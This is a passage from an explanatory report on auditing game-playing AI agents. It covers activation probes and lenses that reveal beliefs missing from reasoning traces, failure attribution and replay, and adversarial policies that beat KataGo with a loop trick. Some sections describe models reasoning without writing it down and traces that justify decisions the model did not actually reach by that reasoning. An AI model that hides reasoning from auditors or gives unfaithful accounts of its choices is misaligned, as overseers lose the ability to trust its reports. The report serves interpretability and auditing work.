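By the end of its reasoning, the model usually defected against every opponent. That is the best reply to three of the programs, and to grim once grim has started defecting, but it is a mistake against tit-for-tat, which makes tit-for-tat the most informative opponent. Suppose both players have just defected. If the model keeps defecting, it can expect 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3 points, over the rest of the game. If it switches to cooperation for good, it gets nothing this round but can expect 0.7 × 3/(1 − 0.7), or 7 points,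 afterwards. The model tended to cooperate when it had identified tit-for-tat and to defect when it hadn't, which is decent evidence of a link between belief and action.

In 94.6% of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong opponent type, the model had the right type earlier in the trace. In round 10 of one game, the probability of tit-for-tat reached nearly 100% around sentence 50 and stayed there until sentence 67, when the model went back to one of its own old defections. By sentence 75, that probability had collapsed and the probability of defecting was rising. From this drop, an auditor would know which of the many second thoughts in a long trace to examine.

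However, the 94.6% figure is less striking than it sounds. The model already named tit-for-tat in about half of these rounds before it had written anything, and in the round 10 example the probability had spiked twice before sentence 50. A reading that swings this much over dozens of sentences will probably land on the right answer at some point. Tirapongprasert and colleagues do not report how long the model held that answer or how often rounds that ended correctly had passed through a wrong one, both of which would help in interpreting the figure.

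A model can also give up the right answer without reasoning badly. After ten rounds of mutual defection, the history in the prompt looks the same whether the opponent is playing tit-for-tat, grim or always defect. The model's mistake may then lie in the earlier rounds that led to this history.

The question may also change what it measures. It offers five named types, a list that never appears in normal play, and so may prompt a comparison the model would not otherwise have made. The probabilities come from the same last layer that produces text, so they are in effect the model's answers to a question, although the researchers describe them as internal readings.

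### Words that never reach the trace

Multiple-choice questions can only test for beliefs that someone thought to ask about. The Jacobian lens, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2026, turns the activations at any layer into a ranked list of words. A fixed matrix, W, converts the last layer's activations into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Applying W directly to earlier layers often fails because those layers encode information differently.

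The lens adds a translation step, as Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) explain in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*. Researchers calculate how a small change in the activations at one layer would change the last layer's activations, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this over many tokens and prompts gives a matrix J for that layer. For activations h, the lens then gives

softmax(W · norm(J h))

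where norm rescales the numbers and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. *Silent Alarm* (2026) warns against treating the result as a prediction of the next word. The list shows what the model could go on to put into words.

In round 17 of a game against tit-for-tat, the model briefly considers the right type for its opponent, then turns to the idea that the opponent is punishing or exploiting it, and defects. About 3% of the way through the trace, the lens lists "exploit", "exploitation" and "exploiting", 605 tokens before the one place where the model writes "exploit". Later, where the trace discusses being stuck in a cycle of mutual defection, the list includes "exploited" and a Chinese word for aversion.

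Tirapongprasert and colleagues then tracked seven families of words across all the games. In 73.9% of rounds, words related to "exploit" appeared among the lens's top 20 at some point but never in the trace. The figure was 70.6% for words about punishment and 96.9% for a family that includes "vulnerable" and "sucker", but only 2.4% for words about reciprocity.

These percentages are hard to interpret without a comparison. The lens lists 20 words at every token of a long trace, so a family of words has many chances to appear, and the researchers report no rate for unrelated words. A trace can also express the idea of exploitation without using any of the listed words.

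The differences between opponents are better evidence that the lens detects something about the game. Words about exploitation appeared in 13.9% of trace segments against the program that always defects and 22.7% against the one that always cooperates. But the traces themselves also differ between opponents. Words about punishment were most common against the random player, which does not punish, though the model may not have detected this.

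The lens is also an approximation, and Yan and colleagues found that its errors are largest in early layers. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, reports that the lens is most informative between roughly 38% and 92% of the way through the layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5. One of the three layers shown for round 17 is layer 8 of 48, well below that range, although the range may differ between models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) report in *Circuits Updates* that some tokens add enough noise to corrupt the average. Their revised lens largely discards these tokens and recovers the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably.

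Nobody has yet suppressed the exploitation signal in these games to see whether the model would cooperate, so the signal, which does not appear in the reasoning trace, is a plausible but unproven cause of the defection in round 17.

### What a trained probe finds

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) uses linear probes, small models trained to read a chosen quantity from a network's activations. The probe takes the activations h from just before the language model names its action, computes Wh + b, and for most quantities converts the result into probabilities. Training adjusts W and b, the probe's own weights, on games where the answer is known, and leaves the language model unchanged. Because the probe can only weight and add numbers, success on new games suggests that the information was already in the activations in a fairly simple form. Researchers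 also use linear probes on game-playing networks that write no text.

Researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B in three settings: repeated games with two actions, a simplified three-player poker, and The Chameleon, a party game in which one player has to bluff without knowing the secret word. They compared what probes read from each model's internal activations with the model's answers when asked directly for the same information. The probes were more accurate in four of five tasks, which were estimating an opponent's strategy, finding the equilibrium of a game, guessing an opponent's card, and identifying the chameleon. The exception was identifying the secret word, for which the researchers could not use an ordinary trained probe.

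The main experiments contained no reasoning traces. The prompt told the model to reply with only its action, and a separate prompt asked for its belief in an equally short form. The results therefore show that brief reports given on request can be less accurate than a probe, but not whether reasoning traces also leave out much of what a model has worked out. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 could reason in a scratchpad first, their reports were much more accurate in almost every task. Sobotka and colleagues could not probe those two models because the models' developers don't provide the activations.

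Their other main result comes from the repeated games, where they used the probe's estimate of the opponent's strategy to calculate which action would earn the most. Playing that action would have earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of games.

That figure counts any improvement, however small, so even a model that gives the best action a probability of 99% would count as falling short. The size of the shortfall is more informative. Llama's play covered only 34.4% of the distance between random and optimal play, and acting on the decoded estimate would have closed nearly all of the remaining gap.

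The payoff result is good evidence that the models played badly with the information they were given, but weaker evidence that they failed to use a belief they held. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, so in about half of such games one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the game printed in their sample prompt, action B earns 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the opponent, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. A model could rule out A there by comparing the payoffs, without any belief about the opponent. A simple linear predictor given only the payoffs and past moves also estimated the opponent's strategy almost as well as the probe did.

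The same predictor did no better than chance at finding the equilibrium or the opponent's type, while the probe did well above chance. The network had evidently computed something about both beyond a record of the moves.

To test whether the direction the probe had learned affects the model's play, Sobotka and colleagues shifted the activations along it. In the repeated games, this moved play towards the intended result in around 70% of trials, compared with 50% expected by chance. For gpt-oss 20B in poker, the effect was at about chance level.

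Some errors had a more mundane cause. Llama favoured whichever action was labelled "A". It often gave the best action a probability above 90% when that action was labelled A, but much less when it was labelled B, and the preference stayed with the letter when the labels were switched. A written explanation would be unlikely to mention this, but anyone can find it by relabelling the actions, without access to the network's internals.

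The gap may also be closing in the simplest games. GPT-5.4 mini would have improved its payoff by acting on its stated beliefs in only 8.5% of two-action games, compared with 28.1% of three-action games.

### A readable answer is not yet a decision

When an agent discusses several moves in turn, a probe that seems to detect its choice may only be detecting the next move it will mention. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained one probe to predict the next candidate mentioned and another to predict the final answer, using the same activations. They tested both on logic puzzles that Qwen3.5-4B solved correctly, at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate. The next-mention probe was right 96.6% of the time, while the final-answer probe was right 22.1% of the time, against about 19% by chance.

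Han and colleagues found the reverse when they used Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice knowledge questions and a probe that could draw on the whole trace so far. The final answer was then easier to decode than the next option the trace would mention, even before any option had appeared in the text. They could not establish which of the three changes caused the reversal.

Difficulty may be part of the explanation. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) found that probes could often read DeepSeek-R1's final answer to easy recall questions from the start of the trace, well before a second model could infer it from the text. On graduate-level science questions, the probes and the second model improved together. Ordinary linear probes performed near chance on this task, so the researchers used probes that combine activations from many tokens. A probe's failure is therefore weak evidence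 that the network lacks the information.

In *Why2Speak* (2026), a model's decision was no easier to predict from its activations than from the text alone for the first three-quarters of the trace. By the end, a probe could predict the decision almost perfectly from the activations, but it may only have been detecting what the model had already written.

Activations are more informative when changing them also changes the choice. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's activations whether it would call an external tool, before it had written any reasoning. Pushing the activations toward the opposite decision reversed the choice in 7–79% of cases, depending on the model and the test. The trace then often justified the new decision, although the researchers had caused it.

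### What an auditor gains, and who can look

In the most awkward version of the flush hand, the agent writes 35% but would call whatever figure it wrote. A probe trained on equities could show whether the activations contain something close to the correct 20%. If they do, the agent probably doesn't need training in counting cards. But the auditor would still have to change the activations or the text repeatedly to find out whether either number affects the call. Probes and lenses are most useful for suggesting which causes to test and where to start in a long trace.

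With open weights, an auditor can do this after the game. The log must contain the exact prompt, the full trace and the model version so that the auditor can run the same text through the same network and recompute the activations. A summary of the trace is not enough. Han and colleagues re-extracted activations from finished text this way and got almost the same result as before. The multiple-choice readings require less access, but the auditor still needs the full trace and a way to make the model continue from any point in it.

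For closed models, including the leader on Game Arena, only the developer and people it authorizes can examine the activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team now puts more effort into monitoring activations and investigating incidents, partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. An outside auditor of such a model may find less of its reasoning in the trace and have no way to examine the rest.

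## Finding the move that lost the game

An agent that loses a long game has usually made several mistakes. The fifth condition for an audit trail is that correcting the faulty step would have changed the result. Researchers call the earliest mistake that meets this condition the decisive error. To find it, they have to work out how the game would have gone if the agent had not made a given mistake.

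### Four candidates in one lost game

This constructed example shows that the decisive error can be hard to spot. The agent plays a dice race game similar to backgammon, in which a player can hit an exposed enemy piece and send it back to the start. For a given position, an engine estimates the agent's chance of winning if both sides play well from there. The last column gives the result when researchers replay the game from that position with the better move for the agent and the original dice, letting both players choose their own moves afterward.

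| Event | Agent's chance of winning | Result with the better move |
|---|---|---|
| Turn 4: the agent stacks its pieces clumsily | 50% → 46% | Loss |
| Turn 4: the opponent replies badly | 46% → 60% | |
| Turn 9: the agent overlooks a threat | 60% → 25% | Loss |
| Turn 9: the opponent overlooks it too | 25% → 62% | |
| Turn 15: the agent leaves a piece exposed | 62% → 52% | Win |
| Turn 15: the opponent rolls a number that hits it | 52% → 10% | |

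The first mistake, at turn 4, lowers the agent's chance of winning by four percentage points, and the largest, at turn 9, lowers it by 35. Both times, the opponent's play restores the agent's chance. Correcting either mistake doesn't save the agent, because the agent still leaves a piece exposed at turn 15. That is the decisive error, although it lowers the chance of winning by only ten points. The biggest drop comes from bad luck on the roll that follows. Of the 36 possible rolls, 11 hit the piece and leave the agent with a 10% chance, while the other 25 would have left it with 70%.

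Which move lost the game depends on whether the researchers keep the same dice and on who plays the rest of the game. With new dice, the safe move at turn 15 would have raised the agent's chances only from 52% to 62%, so it would often have made no difference. A strong engine that took over after a better move at turn 4 might well have won, but it might also have won after the clumsy move, so its win wouldn't show that turn 4 was decisive.

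The decisive error is not always the best one to fix. Against opponents that notice threats, the mistake at turn 9 would reduce the agent's wins by more than three times as much as the one at turn 15.

### Asking a model to find the step

Most research on this problem, known as automated failure attribution, concerns agents that browse the web, write code and send each other messages, and few of the logs it uses come from games. Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, contains 184 failed runs in which human annotators marked the decisive step and the agent responsible. *FALAT* (Rafi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that 126 of the runs come from automatically assembled teams of agents and 58 from a hand-built system. Runs from the hand-built system average 29 steps, compared with nine for the automatically assembled teams.

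The simplest method is to give a language model the whole log and have it name the step where the error occurred. A step-by-step judge instead reads from the beginning and decides at each step whether the error has occurred yet. In a binary search, the judge decides which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step is left. Early results were poor. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) puts the best accuracy on the exact step at about 14%.

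Newer models do better with the same methods. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reran the methods with GLM-5.2, which found the exact step in 17.9% of runs when it read the whole log at once, 27.2% when it went step by step and 31.5% with binary search. When it read the whole log, it came within one step of the right answer in 46.7% of runs, so it named a neighbouring step more often than the correct one, perhaps partly because it counted the steps differently.

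Judges also tend to pick steps that come too late. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang et al., 2026) describes a run in which a wrong click at step 12 takes the browser to an irrelevant page. The agent then spends many steps trying and failing to recover, and these steps look worse than the original click. A lost chess game can look similar, with a quiet positional mistake followed by desperate sacrifices.

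Dependency graphs are meant to separate causes from symptoms by recording which steps use the results of earlier ones. In an example from Deng and colleagues, an agent retrieves a table of films at step 12, and another compares it with a second list at step 16. The count at step 19 is five films in common instead of six because the comparison left out *Demon Slayer*, which is tenth in the table. The graph links these three steps. Since the table was right and the final count only repeats the comparison's result, the error must be at step 16.

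Rafi and colleagues' system, FALAT, first works out how the task should go without looking at the agent's intermediate steps, so that the agent's reasoning can't mislead it. It then labels the links between suspicious steps, such as whether one builds on or corrects another. For the three strongest candidates, it considers whether fixing the step would have rescued the run. Rafi and colleagues call this check counterfactual, but it uses a language model to predict what a rerun would show instead of rerunning anything. FALAT's best accuracy was 46.0% on the automatically assembled teams and 29.1% on the hand-built system.

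Later systems have improved on these figures, except on long logs. Deng and colleagues reached 52.7% across all 184 runs but only 17.2% on those with 33 to 130 steps, a range that includes most full-length chess games if each player's move counts as a step.

Some of the progress probably comes from better models rather than better methods. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Terra reached 52.4% on the automatically assembled teams and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 39.3% on the hand-built system, both with plain prompting. These percentages are consistent with 33 of 63 runs and 11 of 28, so Claude's lead over FALAT on the hand-built system could easily be chance.

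Zheng and colleagues also found that small judges encode information that doesn't show up in their answers. Qwen2.5-7B named the right step in at most 14.3% of the automatically assembled runs, while a linear probe on its activations identified it in 47.6%.

### Planted errors are easier to find

Human labels for the decisive step are uncertain. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* that annotators have no perfect replacement for the faulty action and can't regenerate the run from the corrected step.

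*Who&When Pro*, a larger benchmark from 2026, avoids this by replaying a successful run up to a chosen step, injecting an error there and letting the run continue. It keeps only cases in which the error turns success into failure, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This leaves 12,326 failed runs with a known cause.

Methods score much higher on runs with planted errors than on natural failures. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a simple ranking model on the words and letter sequences in each step, and it found 90.9% of the planted errors. The same method, trained separately on two collections of natural failures, found 27.1% and 37.5%. Part of the gap arises because the planted set has far more training examples, and because its logs average only about six entries, so random guesses are right nearly a third of the time.

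But planted errors can also be recognizable without the rest of the run. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 runs of ALFAgent, an agent that plays a text game about household tasks. In one run, the agent declares a book ready to be placed although an earlier step records that the book isn't there. Finding that error should require comparing the two steps, but a simple classifier that read each step in isolation identified the faulty step in all 311 runs. GPT-4.1, which could read the whole run, identified it in 58.8%.

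In 310 of the runs, the agent's reasoning also stops right after the planted error, a side effect of how the benchmark injects errors. Models trained on these logs found nearly every error. When Xu and Gao, who trained the models, filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, the models' scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, compared with about four for GPT-4.1. So a high score on planted errors is weak evidence that a judge could find the losing move in a real game.

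### Replaying from the middle

Games remove both of the obstacles that Yeh and colleagues describe. An engine can often supply a better move, and researchers can restore the position and play on. This is counterfactual replay. Shah's version, designed for tool-using agents, works as follows:

1. Record the exact input that the agent had at every step.
2. Return to one step, keep everything before it, and have the same model choose again from the same input.
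3. Let the run continue to the end, with the model making every later choice afresh.
4. Repeat this many times and compare the share of failures with the original result.
5. Do the same for the other steps.

Resampling in this way doesn't require anyone to know the right move. It measures how much depended on the choice at that step.

Replaying a game from an earlier move also changes the moves after it, which makes it hard to tell which move lost the game. Suppose a game has three moves and only the second matters. The agent got that move wrong in the recorded game. It gets it wrong half the time, and then always loses. Replays from the third move all end in a loss. Half the replays from the second move end in a loss, but so do half the replays from the first, because the agent gets another try at the second move. The first move therefore looks as important as the second, although it has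 no effect.

Shah picks the latest step from which replays still do reliably better than the original run. In this example, the rule correctly picks the second move. But it looks for the last chance to avoid failure, which may not be a mistake. In the dice game, the agent still has a 10% chance of winning after the opponent hits its piece. Replays with new dice from a later turn will occasionally win, so with enough of them the rule could pick a turn on which the agent played well.

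In games with dice or cards, it is better to compare replays that change the move with replays that keep it and redo only what follows. Both sets then get new rolls or draws, and the difference between their results shows how much the move hurt the player's chances. The drop in a learned policy's value estimate after a bad move measures something similar. Shah draws on methods that reinforcement learning researchers developed for deciding which actions deserve credit for a result.

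Resampling also misses any mistake an agent always makes. The poker agent that calls with every flush draw would call again in every replay. So Shah's software can also force a chosen action, replace an observation, edit the earlier text or switch to another model.

Sometimes a combination of mistakes loses the game. An agent might survive either of two weakening moves but not both. Correcting either one would then save the game, so each appears fully responsible when tested separately. Shah divides the responsibility using Shapley values, which average a step's effect over many combinations of the other steps. In a simulated process with two jointly responsible steps and one irrelevant step, the method assigned 0.44 and 0.45 to the responsible steps and about 0 to the irrelevant one. Shah checked the method's accuracy only on small simulations like this one, so there is little evidence of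 how well it would work on a long game.

As with the edited opponent profiles in poker, a replay needs a control in which nothing has changed. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) includes one for social-deduction games, in which players try to figure out from conversation who is secretly working against them. The researchers saved 30 games at the start of each day, then replayed each day with one player's wording altered. They also replayed each day twice with the wording unchanged. To reduce noise further, they reused the saved responses up to the first altered speech.

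### What replay has found in games

*LocusRL* (Luan, Xin and colleagues, 2026) used replay to confirm the cause of a loss in Connect Four. It compared two players based on the language model Qwen. One had trained only on game results, while the other also received rewards for individual moves, based on another language model's scores. The player trained only on results won 75 of 180 games, and the other won 65. The entire difference came from a single pair of games that recurred ten times.

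In that pair, the first 18 moves were identical, and the player to move could then win immediately in column 1 or column 5. The player trained on results alone chose column 1. The other proposed a column that was already full and used up its three attempts, so the surrounding software made a legal move for it in column 0, and it went on to lose.

Luan and colleagues replayed the 18 moves, substituted a winning column and confirmed that the game ended in a win, so they did not have to guess how either player would have continued. The same repair turned 20 recorded losses into wins, but all 20 had the same board. This is strong evidence about that position but little evidence of how often such errors occur.

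The record of proposed and rejected moves showed that the software, not the model, had chosen the losing column, so a fallback that checked for immediate wins would have saved the game. Someone who saw only the moves on the board would have concluded that the model missed a win. Luan and colleagues identified the source of the losing move without any written reasoning, but they did not learn why the model kept proposing an illegal move.

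Some losing moves can be found without a replay. *Feedback That Backfires in Games* (2026) uses a one-move check to identify losing moves in Connect Four. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, it uses exhaustive search to prove that a push has made the puzzle unsolvable.

In *Environment-Grounded Automated Prompt Optimization for LLM Game Agents*, Fernandes, Fehring and colleagues (2026) try to separate errors in describing the scene from errors in planning. Their agent plays BabyAI, a set of tasks in a small grid world. One call to the model describes the scene, and a second uses that description, without the original observation, to choose an action. After a batch of episodes, another model decides which of the two prompts is at fault and why, and a further call rewrites that prompt. The researchers keep the new version only if the agent's average score improves in new test episodes.

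On the task of placing one object next to another, the success rate rose from near zero to as much as 72.5%. This shows that the new prompts help, but not that the diagnoses were right. The models that diagnose failures and rewrite the prompts have access to the rules of movement, which the original prompts leave out. A new prompt may help because it includes those rules, whichever part of the agent caused the failure.

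The split design allows a more direct test. A researcher could take a failed episode, replace the faulty description with a correct one and let the second call choose again. If it now chose well, the description was the problem, and if it still chose badly, the planning was also at fault.

### What the trace adds to a replay

Replay can locate a losing move as well for a learned policy as for a language-model agent. Researchers can restore the position, force a different move, let the network play on and count the results. Replaying a learned policy also takes less computation. Fifty replays from each of an agent's forty moves require about 41,000 new moves from the agent. A small network can produce these quickly, but a language model may write pages of reasoning for each one. *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter* (2026) reduces this kind of computation in question answering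 by training a predictor to estimate the difference between two choices where a full replay would take too much.

With either kind of agent, researchers also need an opponent that can continue the game. They can restore the map from one of AlphaStar's losses to a human, but not the human's state of mind. A language-model opponent may be unavailable if its maker has replaced it.

Readers can use the reasoning trace to form a hypothesis about why the agent made the move. In a board game described in *Experience-Sensitive Game Learning* (2026), the agent's notes included an instruction to check how the opponent could respond around each open corner. The agent could name this check but did not carry it out reliably, and it later had to pass twice because it had no legal move. The researchers conclude that it should have been able to foresee this by comparing its options properly. This explanation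 is plausible, and more specific than anything a reader could infer from a list of moves. The researchers could test it by returning to the earlier position, writing the completed check into the agent's reasoning, and seeing whether the agent chose a different move and still had legal moves later.

In the flush hand, researchers could test the move and the explanation separately. To test the move, they could replay the call once with each of the 44 unseen cards and compare the results with folding. This would give the average loss of 8.4 chips, regardless of which last card was dealt. The same replay works just as well for a learned policy.

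To test the explanation, the auditor would change 35% to 18% in the text and rerun the agent many times, with reruns of the original text as a control. If the agent calls just as often after the edit, the auditor still knows which move lost the chips, but not why the agent made it.

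## What is hidden in a policy trained to win, and what can be recovered

Replay can locate the losing move of a learned policy, but it doesn't explain why the policy chose that move. Anyone with a copy of the program can read every weight and activation, the value estimate for every position, and every line of play the search examined, even though such networks are often called opaque. But this data doesn't include reasons, so a person has to guess what it means and then test the guess.

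A learned policy is opaque in the sense that no part of its computation is an explanation of why it chose a move, even though all of the computation can be inspected. A language model's network is opaque in the same way, regardless of what text the model writes.

Someone investigating a blunder could be asking any of three questions:

- Which move was the mistake?
- What in the position led the network to play it?
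- What procedure does the network follow, and why does it fail here?

An engine or a replay can often identify the bad move, and small changes to the position can reveal what the network responded to. The procedure the network used to choose the move is much harder to recover, but without it an auditor can't say with confidence where the same mistake will happen again.

The first three conditions for an audit trail concern the agent's text, so a policy that writes nothing cannot meet them. The other two have equivalents, because researchers can still replay the game and can alter an input or an activation instead of the text.

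### How a weak program beat KataGo

The best-documented flaw in a superhuman policy comes from Go, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid to surround territory. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points beside it are its liberties. A player captures a group by filling its last liberty.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program, the adversary, to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo had learned through self-play, much as AlphaZero did. The adversary played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query its network but not read its weights. Training the adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo. The table shows how often the adversary won at different amounts of KataGo search per move.

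| KataGo's search per move (positions) | Games | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players when it searches 4,096 positions per move. Searching 10 million takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. The adversary ranked at about the level of a novice on a public Go server, and one of the researchers, also a novice, beat it.

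The adversary wins with one trick. It leads KataGo to build a large group that curls around some of the adversary's stones and connects back to itself in a loop, then slowly surrounds the loop and captures it. In one game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. The adversary started setting up the loop at move 20 and surrounding it at move 74, and KataGo could have saved the group until move 189. Someone who had played for only a few months might have found the saving move. The team's Go expert learned the trick from the game records and used it to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games. The trick worked even when the expert gave the bot the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start.

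The flaw had not shown up in KataGo's results. Enthusiasts and professionals had used the program since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited it. David Wu, who created KataGo, estimated in a 2023 forum discussion that large loops whose survival is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1% of games. Even if KataGo lost all of those games, its win rate would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, a change that would take a million games or more to measure against an equal opponent.

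A good result can also hide a lack of understanding. A much earlier version of KataGo survived some of these attacks better than the strongest version. The Go expert who studied the games thought that it had not detected the trap either, but that it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, some of which happened to save the group.

### An evaluation that shares the mistake

In these games, the drop in the value estimate that normally points to a bad move came too late. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and the estimate often collapsed one move before the capture.

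A Go expert reviewed 25 games that KataGo lost at each of two levels of search and marked the last move at which KataGo could still have won. The capture of KataGo's stones came an average of 6.4 moves later in the games with less search and 8.4 moves later in those where it searched 10 million positions per move. An auditor who blamed the move just before the capture would usually have picked one made when the game was already lost.

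More search helps up to a point. The expert chose ten board positions where KataGo had played a losing move after searching 1,600 positions. When it searched 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five board positions from games where KataGo had searched a million positions per move, it still preferred a losing move after searching a billion.

People would normally use an engine like KataGo to check a game of Go. Here, the engine used as the reference had the same flaw as the player, so a human had to identify the wrong move. If KataGo had written a trace that included a count of the group's liberties, anyone could have compared that count with the board.

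### From the loop to a cause

To find out what KataGo was responding to, Wang and colleagues made pairs of almost identical positions. In one position from a real game, changing the colour of a single stone breaks the loop. The change affects the score by at most one point and does not alter the best move or which groups live. Yet many versions of KataGo evaluate the two boards very differently. This is strong evidence that the loop itself, rather than some other feature of these unusual games, misleads the network.

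They then compared the network's activations on each pair. In layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels (each a grid of numbers covering the board) differed across the whole board. The same channels had changed in a later version of KataGo that had trained on positions with loops. When the researchers moved a stone in a position whose loop was already broken, these channels showed nothing unusual.

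That narrows the search considerably, but it does not reveal the procedure. Wang and colleagues warn that the channels in layer 26 may be affected by the problem rather than cause it, because other measurements already showed differences around layer 21. They also compared activations without altering them, so they did not test whether correcting those channels would correct the move.

Wu proposed a procedure that would produce this error. KataGo's network is mostly convolutional, so in each layer, each point on the board exchanges information only with its neighbours. A simple way to count a group's liberties is for each stone to add its own liberties to the number it receives from one side and pass the total to the other side.

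Suppose a group has 20 stones in a row and two liberties, each touching one stone. Adding the messages that reach a stone from both directions, plus any liberty of its own, gives the correct count of two. If the row closes into a ring and the messages travel for 40 layers, they go around twice in each direction. Each liberty is then counted four times, for a total of eight, so a group that is two moves from capture looks safe.

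Avoiding this would take a more complicated method, and loops are so rare that training does little to teach it to the network. Wu put the probability that this account is broadly right at more than 70%. It fits the edited positions well, since a surrounding group that doesn't connect back to itself causes no trouble, even when the tactical situation is otherwise the same.

A later experiment counts against part of the theory. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained a Go program that uses a transformer, in which every point can exchange information with every other point in a single layer. The program reached the level of top human players, but an adversary adapted to it won 78% of games with the loop trick, even though the program searched 65,536 positions per move. The original adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5%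 of games at a lower search setting.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolution is not the cause, although they allow that a much deeper transformer might do better. They suggest self-play as the likely remaining cause, because a program that only plays against itself may never explore such positions. They reached this suggestion by elimination and did not train a comparable program without self-play. The suggestion is also compatible with the other half of Wu's theory, that loops are too rare in the training games for the network to learn them properly.

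Wu has since given a somewhat different account in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo*, an edited interview. He says that people are not entirely sure why networks make this mistake, and stresses a rule of thumb about eyes, the enclosed empty points that keep a group alive. Roughly, an eye is false if the opponent holds two of the four points diagonal to it. The rule usually works but can fail for groups in a loop. A network might well use both this shortcut and the faulty count, but neither account includes a demonstration that KataGo uses either.

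Researchers know which moves lost these games and which feature of the board led to the program's error, but they have only a plausible conjecture about the procedure that produced it.

### Repair without a diagnosis

Developers can try to fix a mistake without knowing its cause by training on more positions where it occurs. Since December 2022, a small share of KataGo's self-play games, initially 0.08%, have started from positions with loops. Wu spent several hours adding contrasting examples by hand. The original adversary soon stopped winning, except when KataGo searched very little.

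Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries against the patched versions. One used a variation of the loop to beat the strongest network from the end of 2023 in 65% of games when that network searched 4,096 positions per move. After KataGo's developer added positions from that attack too, another adversary used a larger, more oblong loop to win 56% of games against the May 2024 version, which searched 65,536 positions per move.

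They also found a different flaw. One adversary got KataGo to give up two stones for no benefit, in a position where a rule against repeating earlier positions prevented KataGo from recapturing. This worked in 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, and less often when it searched more. The network already had an input that marks moves as illegal under that rule.

In another experiment, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. The final defender rarely lost to the adversaries from earlier rounds. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's computation, beat it in 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The ninth adversary in the main series did better against heavy search, winning 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move.

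The defences made attacks harder but did not remove the weakness. To a human player, the new loops pose much the same problem as the old ones. A network that had learned to judge loops in general should have handled the new ones too, so the network had probably learned to recognise only particular kinds. In the interview, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the formerly troublesome positions correctly, but that nobody knows how to make it reliable on all of them.

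### Heat maps and altered games

For most learned policies, researchers don't have a team of adversaries and Go experts, so they rely on general methods for explaining a network after the fact. A common one is the saliency map, a heat map laid over the screen to show which parts affect the network's output. One version blurs a small region, measures how much the output changes, and repeats this across the screen.

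Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed 90 papers and found 11 that used saliency maps to support claims about how an agent behaves. Those 11 papers made 46 such claims, 40 of which went beyond where the agent was "looking" and proposed an explanation of its behaviour. Only three of the 46 came with additional or more direct experimental evidence.

Some of the explanations were hard to test. According to one, an agent had noticed a diver but "misunderstood" it as an enemy. This resembles a line from a language model's reasoning trace, but a human observer wrote it. The map may show that the diver's pixels mattered, but not that the network had anything like a concept of an enemy.

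Atrey and colleagues propose turning each explanation into a prediction and changing the game to test it. Their example is Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break a wall of bricks. Strong players open a tunnel through the wall so the ball can bounce around behind it. The saliency map of a trained agent highlighted the area around a partly open tunnel, which seems to support the popular claim that such agents learn to aim at tunnels.

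If the agent had learned to recognise tunnels, a tunnel elsewhere in the wall should light up too. The researchers tested this in a version of Breakout that let them edit the game state. They mirrored the wall, shifted it sideways, and also moved the ball and paddle along with it. The heat around the tunnel did not reliably move with the tunnel.

This is good evidence that the agent has no general concept of tunnels. But the agent may have learned to aim at an opening in one familiar place, so the evidence does not show that it ignored the original tunnel. The heat map does not measure aiming directly, so a stronger test would also record where the agent sends the ball after the wall moves.

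Editing the game has an advantage over blurring the screen because the result can still be a legal position, such as a mirrored wall in Breakout. The network may never have seen a blurred patch, so its response to one may reveal little about normal play. The pairs of Go positions with and without a loop have the same advantage, and they led to a much more specific conclusion than a heat map could.

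### Do explanations help anyone find a fault?

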